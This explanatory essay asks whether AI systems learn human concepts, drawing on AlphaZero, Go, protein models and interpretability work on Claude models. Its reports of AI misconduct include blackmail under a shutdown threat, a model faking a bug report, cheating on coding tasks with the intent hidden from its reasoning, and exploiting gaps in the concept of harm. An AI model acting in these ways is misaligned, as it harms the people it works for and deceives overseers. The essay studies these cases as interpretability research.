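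Separate training runs didn't always produce the same play, either. In the Ruy Lopez, a centuries-old chess opening, Black's two main replies on the third move are the traditional pawn move to a6 and the Berlin defence, which players long considered slightly worse until Kramnik made it popular at the top level. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times. Two of the networks gave the Berlin defence a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the pawn move a probability almost as high. McGrath and colleagues note that there is little theoretical difference between the two replies.

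This is a small but real example of a problem with several equally good solutions, like the four ways of splitting the circle of hues. All four networks had the same design and learned the same game, and the solution each one found depended on chance. But preferring a different opening is a much smaller difference than using different concepts, and the probes gave consistent results across the two runs that McGrath and colleagues compared.

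### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to find concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and to teach them to four top grandmasters.

Schut and colleagues looked for concepts using AlphaZero's search, which follows several possible lines of play from a position and prefers one. They compared the network's internal numbers along the preferred line with those along the rejected ones, and looked for a direction in the space of these numbers that separated the two, using as few of the numbers as possible. Each direction was a candidate concept. To check that such directions affect play, they pushed the network's internal numbers further along them and looked at whether its choice of moves changed accordingly.

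Most candidates could be noise or well-known ideas. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), a later version of the paper, compares the search for meaningful new concepts to looking for a needle in a haystack. So Schut and colleagues applied two filters.

To filter for novelty, the researchers used the network's representations of human games and of AlphaZero's own games. They dropped a direction if patterns from the human games could reconstruct it as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games could. This test is fairly indirect, because strong players can know an idea but rarely get to use it, so it can be missing from a collection of human games.

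The teachability filter used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. The researchers picked positions where the concept was strongly present and the student mostly chose different moves from its teacher. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. A concept passed if the student improved more than it did after training on unrelated positions.

The grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied other puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and tried a new set. Nobody explained the concepts to them in words. The reported percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles per test for three of the players and 16 for the fourth.

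| Grandmaster | Before study | After study | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 42% | 5 of 12 |
| Second | 33% | 58% | 3 of 12 |
| Third | 25% | 42% | 2 of 12 |
| Fourth | 38% | 44% | 1 of 16 |

Together, the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, but that would happen by chance one time in 16 if each had been equally likely to get better or worse. The fourth player improved by a single puzzle. No comparison group studied ordinary puzzles, so some of the improvement could have come from getting used to the task or from an easier final set.

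Even if the improvement is real, we don't know what the players learned. They saw AlphaZero's moves and had to work out the reasons themselves, so they may have found a different rule that happened to give the same answers. They still missed more than half of the final puzzles. The study is best read as showing that some of the best players in the world can probably learn a few of AlphaZero's less familiar ideas. Ordinary players might need far longer, or might never learn them.

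### How Go players changed

Go offers a much larger sample, because thousands of players have studied with strong programs. Filan wrote in his review of *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* that players had changed their minds about which corner variations favour which side. They also found it easier to review their games, because a program could show them the probability of winning after each move and how play might continue.

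Minkyu Shin and colleagues measured the change in a 2023 study, using a strong program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The moves began to improve noticeably after programs surpassed people. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried before in the same situation, and these tended to be better than earlier new moves.

Some of this improvement may come from memorising openings. A program also judged the moves, so players who copied programs would score well. But a player who has memorised a sequence still has to choose a move when the opponent departs from it, and some understanding probably helps with that. The results suggest that professionals, at least, can understand many of the ideas in superhuman Go.

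But players learned these ideas from the programs' moves and evaluations, not from their internal numbers. Filan knew of no new Go knowledge that had come from looking inside a program, and said nobody seemed to know whether the programs had learned the mathematical theory of the late endgame. Checking this would be a useful test, because the late endgame is the one part of Go where mathematicians have a satisfactory theory to compare with what a network has learned.

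### Proteins and genomes

Biology is a harder test because nobody designed the rules and people don't know all of them. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, which biologists write as a string of letters. Protein language models learn by predicting missing letters, and they do this far better than any person can.

In 2024, Elana Simon and James Zou used sparse autoencoders to examine ESM-2, a widely used protein model. They found up to 2,548 features in a single layer that matched up to 143 known biological concepts, such as the sites where a protein binds to other molecules. Researchers applied the same tool to Evo 2, a 2025 model trained on DNA from across the tree of life. The features they found included ones for the borders between the coding and non-coding parts of genes, and for viral DNA inside bacterial genomes.

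ESM-2 and Evo 2 trained without biologists' labels, so they learned these distinctions largely from the sequences alone. But researchers identified the features by comparing them with existing databases, and like probing for known chess concepts, this can't identify concepts people don't already have. A feature that matches nothing in the databases could be noise, an artifact of the autoencoder or something biologists haven't discovered.

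Simon and Zou found a few features that were active on proteins whose database entries lacked the matching label, which suggested that the entries were incomplete. If so, these features would extend a known concept to more proteins without adding a new concept.

In January 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire said it had found a new class of markers for Alzheimer's disease by examining a model trained on DNA fragments from blood. The model relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments, which cancer researchers were already using, so the concept was familiar even if its use for Alzheimer's was new. Independent tests on other patients are needed to show whether the markers work.

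A scientific model also won't necessarily learn the concepts a scientist would want. The network that predicted orbits almost perfectly, for example, did not learn Newton's law. Models of molecules and materials become more alike as they become more accurate, but their similarity doesn't show whether people have a name for what they share.

### Ideas in a computer-written proof

A proof is easier to examine than a network's internal numbers because every step is written out. Software such as Lean can check each step, so we can be certain a proof is correct even if nobody understands why it works.

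In January 2026, two AI systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle, produced a Lean proof that settled problem 728 on a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem asks when one product of factorials divides another. Nat Sothanaphan translated the proof into ordinary mathematics in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* and found that its overall strategy resembled earlier work by Erdős and by Carl Pomerance.

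One of its main tools is a theorem that Ernst Kummer proved in 1852. It shows how to count carries in addition to find how many times a prime divides the number of ways to choose some items from a set. For example, there are 20 ways to choose three items from six. To find how many times 2 divides 20, we write 3 in binary as 11 and add it to itself. The sum is 110, with two carries, so 2 divides 20 exactly twice (20 = 2 × 2 × 5).

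The systems had therefore combined existing human ideas, and a person could explain the result. We would expect this from systems that had learned from a great deal of human mathematics, so it is weaker evidence about convergence than AlphaZero is. We also can't infer from one proof what more capable systems will do, particularly on problems where the known methods have failed.

### Could people understand everything a capable system uses?

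Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this question into a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong version is that people could understand everything important to the behaviour of certain intelligent systems, and the weak version is that they could understand most of it. People may need plenty of time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. The opposite would be a system that relies heavily on "alien concepts", their term for concepts that people could not understand with any amount of explanation.

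They argue that interpretability research can't succeed without some version of the principle, but they don't argue that the principle is true. They also leave open which systems it covers. Computers can all simulate one another given enough time and memory, and there might similarly be a class of minds that can all understand one another's explanations. Nobody has yet defined that class or shown that people and advanced AI systems would both belong to it.

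The cases from Go and chess support the principle, but Schut and colleagues' concepts were a selected sample, because the teachability filter removed any concept that a weaker copy of AlphaZero couldn't learn from examples. If AlphaZero has concepts that people can't learn, the filter probably removed many of them, along with a lot of noise. To estimate how much of AlphaZero people could understand, researchers would also have to try teaching people some of the rejected concepts and work out how much of AlphaZero's strength depends on them.

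Another difficulty is that AlphaZero plays at a superhuman level only when its network is combined with search. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that explaining a network may not be enough to explain the larger system around it. A move might be best because of a general idea, or because one line out of thousands happens to work. In the second case, a person could check the line move by move without learning anything that would help in the next game.

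Endgame tables are an extreme example. Programs have worked backwards from checkmate to find perfect play in every chess position with seven or fewer pieces. In one of these positions, the winning side needs 549 moves to force mate. Anyone can understand the procedure that produced the tables, but nobody has found a set of ideas that would let a person play such an endgame perfectly. A system can therefore play far better than people without having any concepts to teach them. This doesn't refute the principle, because a table is only a list of answers and may contain no explanation.

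The principle also sets no time limit, which matters to anyone overseeing a system. If a system had 10,000 unfamiliar concepts and a person could master one a day, learning them all would take more than 27 years.

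## Does learning from human text and dealing with people force human concepts?

Unlike AlphaZero, language models learn from what people have written, and developers then train them to work with people. Both kinds of training could push a system towards human concepts even where learning about the rest of the world would not. The effect might be strongest for ideas such as betrayal, harm and honesty, which matter a great deal to anyone who wants the system to behave well.

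### Trees and betrayals

Ngo thought an AI system might share our concept of a tree but not our concept of betrayal. Whether an act is a betrayal depends on what people promised, expected and believed, which depends in turn on their having concepts such as "promise". A photograph usually shows whether something is a tree, but it can't show whether a clerk handing an envelope of documents to a rival firm is betraying an employer. It is a betrayal if the employer trusted the clerk to keep the documents secret, and an errand if the employer asked for the delivery.

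Shah replied that a system that deals with people has good reason to learn the concept of betrayal anyway. An employer who discovers a betrayal will probably dismiss the clerk, warn other firms and stay suspicious for years. A system could learn such reactions separately for leaked documents, affairs and broken treaties, but with 50 kinds of betrayal and 20 typical reactions, it would have to learn 1,000 links. If it first works out whether something is a betrayal, it needs only 70.

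In one respect, the dependence on human minds helps Shah's case. Trees grow the same way whatever people call them, so a better concept of "tree" might exist. But people's reactions to betrayal depend on their own idea of it, and a system with a different idea would often predict those reactions wrongly.

The system doesn't have to use the concept for anything else, though. An anthropologist can learn which foods a community considers unclean, and predict who will refuse what, without avoiding those foods. People also disagree about what counts as betrayal, for example when a politician changes parties, so a good predictor would need several versions of the concept.

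### What a predictor of people learns

Hobson, who defended the sceptical side of the original exchange, granted that an AI trained on text might share our concepts, because they might be the best ones for predicting our writing. The exchange was mainly about image classifiers, so this point matters more now than it did then. Del Rivo mentions a stronger view, that learning a language simply means learning its concepts, and considers it partly correct.

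The online essay *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* agrees that a predictor will learn something that corresponds to "tree", but distinguishes the test people apply from the thing they are trying to identify. A good enough plastic tree can pass the test, and someone fooled by it will call it a tree, so a system needs the test to predict what people will say and do. The thing they are trying to identify is less useful for prediction and may not be well defined, since people who kept studying botany might never settle on what a tree is.

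According to the essay, predictors will probably also learn facts that people have no concepts for. If a system predicts what a camera will record next, some of the facts that help it will be ones nobody understands, so nobody could have supplied them as labels in training. Such a system might use its own concepts to predict most of the world and a more human-like set only to predict people. The main hope in the essay is that some abstractions are universal enough to make translation between the two sets easy, but its forecast is that the sets will diverge as systems become more capable.

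One reader objected that a system that people reward for cutting down trees would have to learn which real things the word "tree" refers to. The reply was that the people giving the rewards can be fooled, for instance with a papier-mâché tree. The reader has a point for most everyday tasks, because a convincing fake usually takes more work than the real thing. The difference between the real thing and a convincing fake matters most where deceiving people is easier than doing what they want.

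Text prediction is also an odd task for a person. In some models, "tree" becomes a different token depending on whether it is capitalized or follows a space, yet the same token is used for an oak and a family tree. Much of the training text is computer logs. The essay acknowledges that models are still very good with language.

### Reading words a model hasn't said

Researchers can look inside language models for social and moral concepts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) does this for several of Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. Its tool, the Jacobian lens, lists the words that a model's internal state makes it more likely to say, now or later, even if it never says them.

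For each layer, they calculate how a tiny change in the numbers at one token would change the numbers in the final layer, both at that token and at later ones. They average the results over 1,000 passages of text:

J = average of (change in final layer / change in this layer)

J is a matrix, or table of numbers. Multiplying a layer's numbers by J and then applying the usual output step gives a score for every token in the model's vocabulary.

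The averaging separates a direction's general meaning from its effect in one context. Suppose pushing in some direction raises the score for "France" by 2 in each of ten passages. It also raises the score for "Paris" by 5, but only in the one passage that asks for a capital. The averages are 2 and 0.5, so "France" is the best label for the direction.

In one test, Sonnet 4.5 had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, these swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time. The swaps are stronger evidence than a successful probe because they show that the model uses the direction.

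Some of these directions work across languages. When the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the lens showed the English word "big" in the middle layers. Replacing "big" with "long" made the model answer with the Chinese word for "long". In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of reviews that Anthropic invited, Neel Nanda suggests less interesting explanations. Words with the same meaning may have similar directions in both languages, and English words may rank higher just because their directions are longer. He still thinks the overall evidence favours English as the model's default.

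Nanda and two colleagues also reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. On ambiguous sentences, they found Chinese characters meaning roughly "what does this mean", which seemed to affect how the model interpreted the sentence.

### Leverage, fraud and grief

In one fictional scenario, Sonnet 4.5 read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. The lens showed "leverage" and "scandal" as the model read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" as it read about the shutdown. In another case, a later model, Opus 4.6, failed to find a bug in software and decided to insert one and report it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed course, then "fake" before the model wrote anything about deception.

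These words appear in situations where a person might use them, so the models have at least rough versions of the concepts. But the examples don't show where the concepts' boundaries are. A model could apply the word "fraud" as people do in all the obvious cases and still apply it differently in an unusual one.

Gurnee and colleagues also compared a model trained only to predict text with a version trained further as an assistant. Both responded sympathetically to users who mentioned a death while asking for practical help. In the assistant version, words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked near the top while it was reading the user's message, whereas in the text-only version they appeared mainly once it began to reply. The comparison used only nine such messages, but it suggests that text is enough to give a model the concept of grief, and that training it to deal with people makes it apply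 the concept sooner.

### How much of a model's activity has a name?

At a typical token in the middle layers, about 25 of the lens's word directions are clearly active. Together they account for at most 10% of the variance in the model's internal numbers beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who reviewed the work, note that these 25 or so words usually express only one or two coherent ideas per layer. Anthropic says in its summary that these patterns aren't involved in most of what a language model does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts.

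A small share of the variance can still have a large effect. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of a concept, such as a sport, into a part that the word directions could describe and a remainder. The describable part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. They then prompted the model to think of an item from a category and name it, and tried to change its answer by swapping one part or the other at equal strength. Swapping the describable part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

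The word directions also matter more for some tasks than for others. Removing the ten strongest directions at each token across many layers left the model barely able to answer questions like the one about the spider, but hardly changed its scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions or on judging whether sentences were grammatical.

The other 90% or more may still be familiar to humans. Most of the features that sparse autoencoders found and the lens missed dealt with grammar and bookkeeping, which people can understand, though sparse autoencoders don't give a reliable list of features. The lens can also only show single tokens, so "photosynthesis" appears as "phot". An extension that uses short phrases explained 31% of the variance in a smaller Claude model. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 10%, because the researchers first rescaled the numbers so that every direction varied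 equally.

But the lens can't show that a model has an alien concept, because its output is limited to words people already have. An unfamiliar concept might appear as a few loosely related words, or as nonsense. Gurnee and colleagues found some word lists they couldn't interpret, and they don't know whether these were noise or real content.

### New words for machine concepts

The swaps count against the strongest form of Yudkowsky's view, that a language model's contents wouldn't translate into comprehensible human thinking at all. If nothing inside Sonnet 4.5 corresponded to "spider" or "ant", swapping them shouldn't have changed its answer from 8 to 6. Yudkowsky was writing about GPT-3, a much older model, and he could still be right about contents the lens can't identify, or about systems far more capable than today's.

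Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) take a less extreme position in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They assume that people and machines have different concepts, even where those concepts seem to match. In 2017, for example, OpenAI researchers found a single neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues argue that this name encourages people to assume the model's concept is the same as theirs, and that a new word would remind them to find out how it differs.

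Researchers added new words to a language model by training only the numbers that represent each word. One word controlled the length of responses and another made them more varied. Both are human concepts that the researchers taught to the model, so these results show that a new word can stand for a concept, but not that the model has concepts of its own. A third word stood for what the model treats as a good response, which is closer to what an overseer would want to know.

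Hewitt and colleagues also reject the idea that larger models will automatically come to share our concepts. They expect adversarial examples to persist and superhuman systems to widen the gap, since "by definition, we do not yet know how to do what we can't." But a person can understand an idea without being able to use it as well as an expert. Many people who will never play Go like a professional can follow a professional's explanation of a move, and chess grandmasters seem to have learned some of AlphaZero's ideas.

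The case for new words doesn't depend on this prediction. Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words might be enough to describe any machine concept at length. But someone who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would struggle to talk about houseboats and courthouses. An overseer who needs to combine several machine concepts would have the same problem.

### Does reinforcement learning make reasoning less readable?

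Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, such as a correct answer or a working program, so it puts less pressure on the model to stay close to human writing. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. If the reward depends only on the answer, the reasoning doesn't have to be in ordinary language.

There is weak evidence that models can drift away from human concepts. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning without first imitating written examples of reasoning. Its reasoning was often hard to read and mixed languages. When DeepSeek rewarded a model for keeping to one language, the model's performance fell slightly. The evidence is weak because a model that mixes English with Chinese is still using human words.

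Readable reasoning can also be misleading. Later in 2025, OpenAI researchers reported penalising a model whenever its written reasoning showed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. After enough of this training, the model still cheated, but its reasoning no longer showed that intention.

Gurnee and colleagues used their lens on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, giving it 40 ordinary programming requests at several stages of training. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" were almost absent from a comparison model. In the model that cheated, they appeared after training on documents about cheating, became more common after reinforcement learning, and became less common after safety training. In this case, reinforcement learning strengthened concepts that people have words for, but the lens would have missed any new concepts without names.

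Nanda explains that models have had to write down intermediate results on hard problems because they can do only a limited number of steps between one token and the next. Gurnee and colleagues' results fit this, since removing the word directions harmed the model's performance on maths problems much less when it wrote out its working. More capable models can do more steps without writing anything down. Nanda also thinks, without having measured it, that if developers train models extensively to reason in lists of numbers instead of words, the models' representations may drift substantially from human language.

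### Having, using and valuing a concept

A con artist has a good concept of trust and uses it to choose victims, but doesn't value trust. Similarly, an AI system could have an accurate concept of harm, use it to predict how people will react, and still do nothing to avoid causing harm.

A model can also have a concept without using it for the task at hand. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, then replaced the model's internal representation of the language's name with that of a different language.

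| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after replacing "Spanish" with "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway through | Yes | Yes |

The word "Spanish" was active in all of these tasks, but changing it affected only the first two. The model must have continued the passage using information about the language stored in another form. So an overseer who finds "harm" inside a system still has to check whether the system's decisions depend on it.

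A system may behave well because of a different concept from the one we hope for. In the scenario with the emails, Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it attempted blackmail in 13. Its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising that the situation wasn't real. In most of the remaining runs it still refused, often because it considered blackmail wrong. Nanda is cautious about this result because removing the directions may only have stopped the model from writing those words, which could have changed the reasoning that followed.

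The best evidence that a moral concept can guide a model comes from an experiment with Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Gurnee and colleagues trained it to give an ethical reflection if someone interrupted a task to ask for one. They then tested it without any interruption, on 27 cases in which an AI agent had invented a software bug and had to report on its progress. After the training, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 0 is an open admission and 1 is an outright lie. Removing the directions for 176 words such as "ethical" and "truth" raised the trained model's score to 0.22, but had no effect on the model without the extra training.

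The concepts therefore influenced what the model did. This doesn't show that the model values honesty as a person might, because the test didn't reveal whether the model would stay honest if a lie would help it achieve something else.

A system might also value the wrong version of a concept. *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* applies its argument about trees to human values. If a system learns the concept of what people judge to be good, and people can be fooled, then pursuing that concept may lead the system to fool them. One reader suggested that the fallible version might be good enough if the aim is only an honest system that helps to build its successor. The author thought this plausible but worried more about systems far more capable than people.

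### A small error in "harm"

Suppose a city uses an AI system to list its trees. The system counts bamboo and large shrubs as trees, so it classifies 200 of 1,000 plants differently from how residents do. Its concept of a tree is very different from theirs, but the only consequence is that someone has to correct the list.

Suppose a hospital asks a system to consider 1,000 plans for raising its income and choose the most profitable one that doesn't harm patients. People would call 100 of the plans harmful. The system classifies 99 of those as harmful, but it doesn't count harms that patients never discover, so it accepts the other one, a plan to bill confused patients for tests they never had. Learning from text could easily leave such a gap, because people write little about harms they don't notice.

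The system disagrees with people about only one plan in 1,000, a harmful plan that it accepts along with 900 harmless ones. If profit had nothing to do with harm, that plan would have a one in 901 chance of being the most profitable plan the system accepts. But people often have to forbid harmful plans because they are profitable. If this one earns more than any of the harmless plans, the system will choose it every time.

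The large error in "tree" would also matter if the city paid the system for every tree it planted, because the system could fill the parks with bamboo. An error does the most damage when a system gains by exploiting it. This is more likely with "harm", because people use that concept to rule out things that would otherwise be tempting. It is also more likely with more capable systems. A system that could consider a million plans, with the same error rate, would have about 1,000 harmful plans to choose from.
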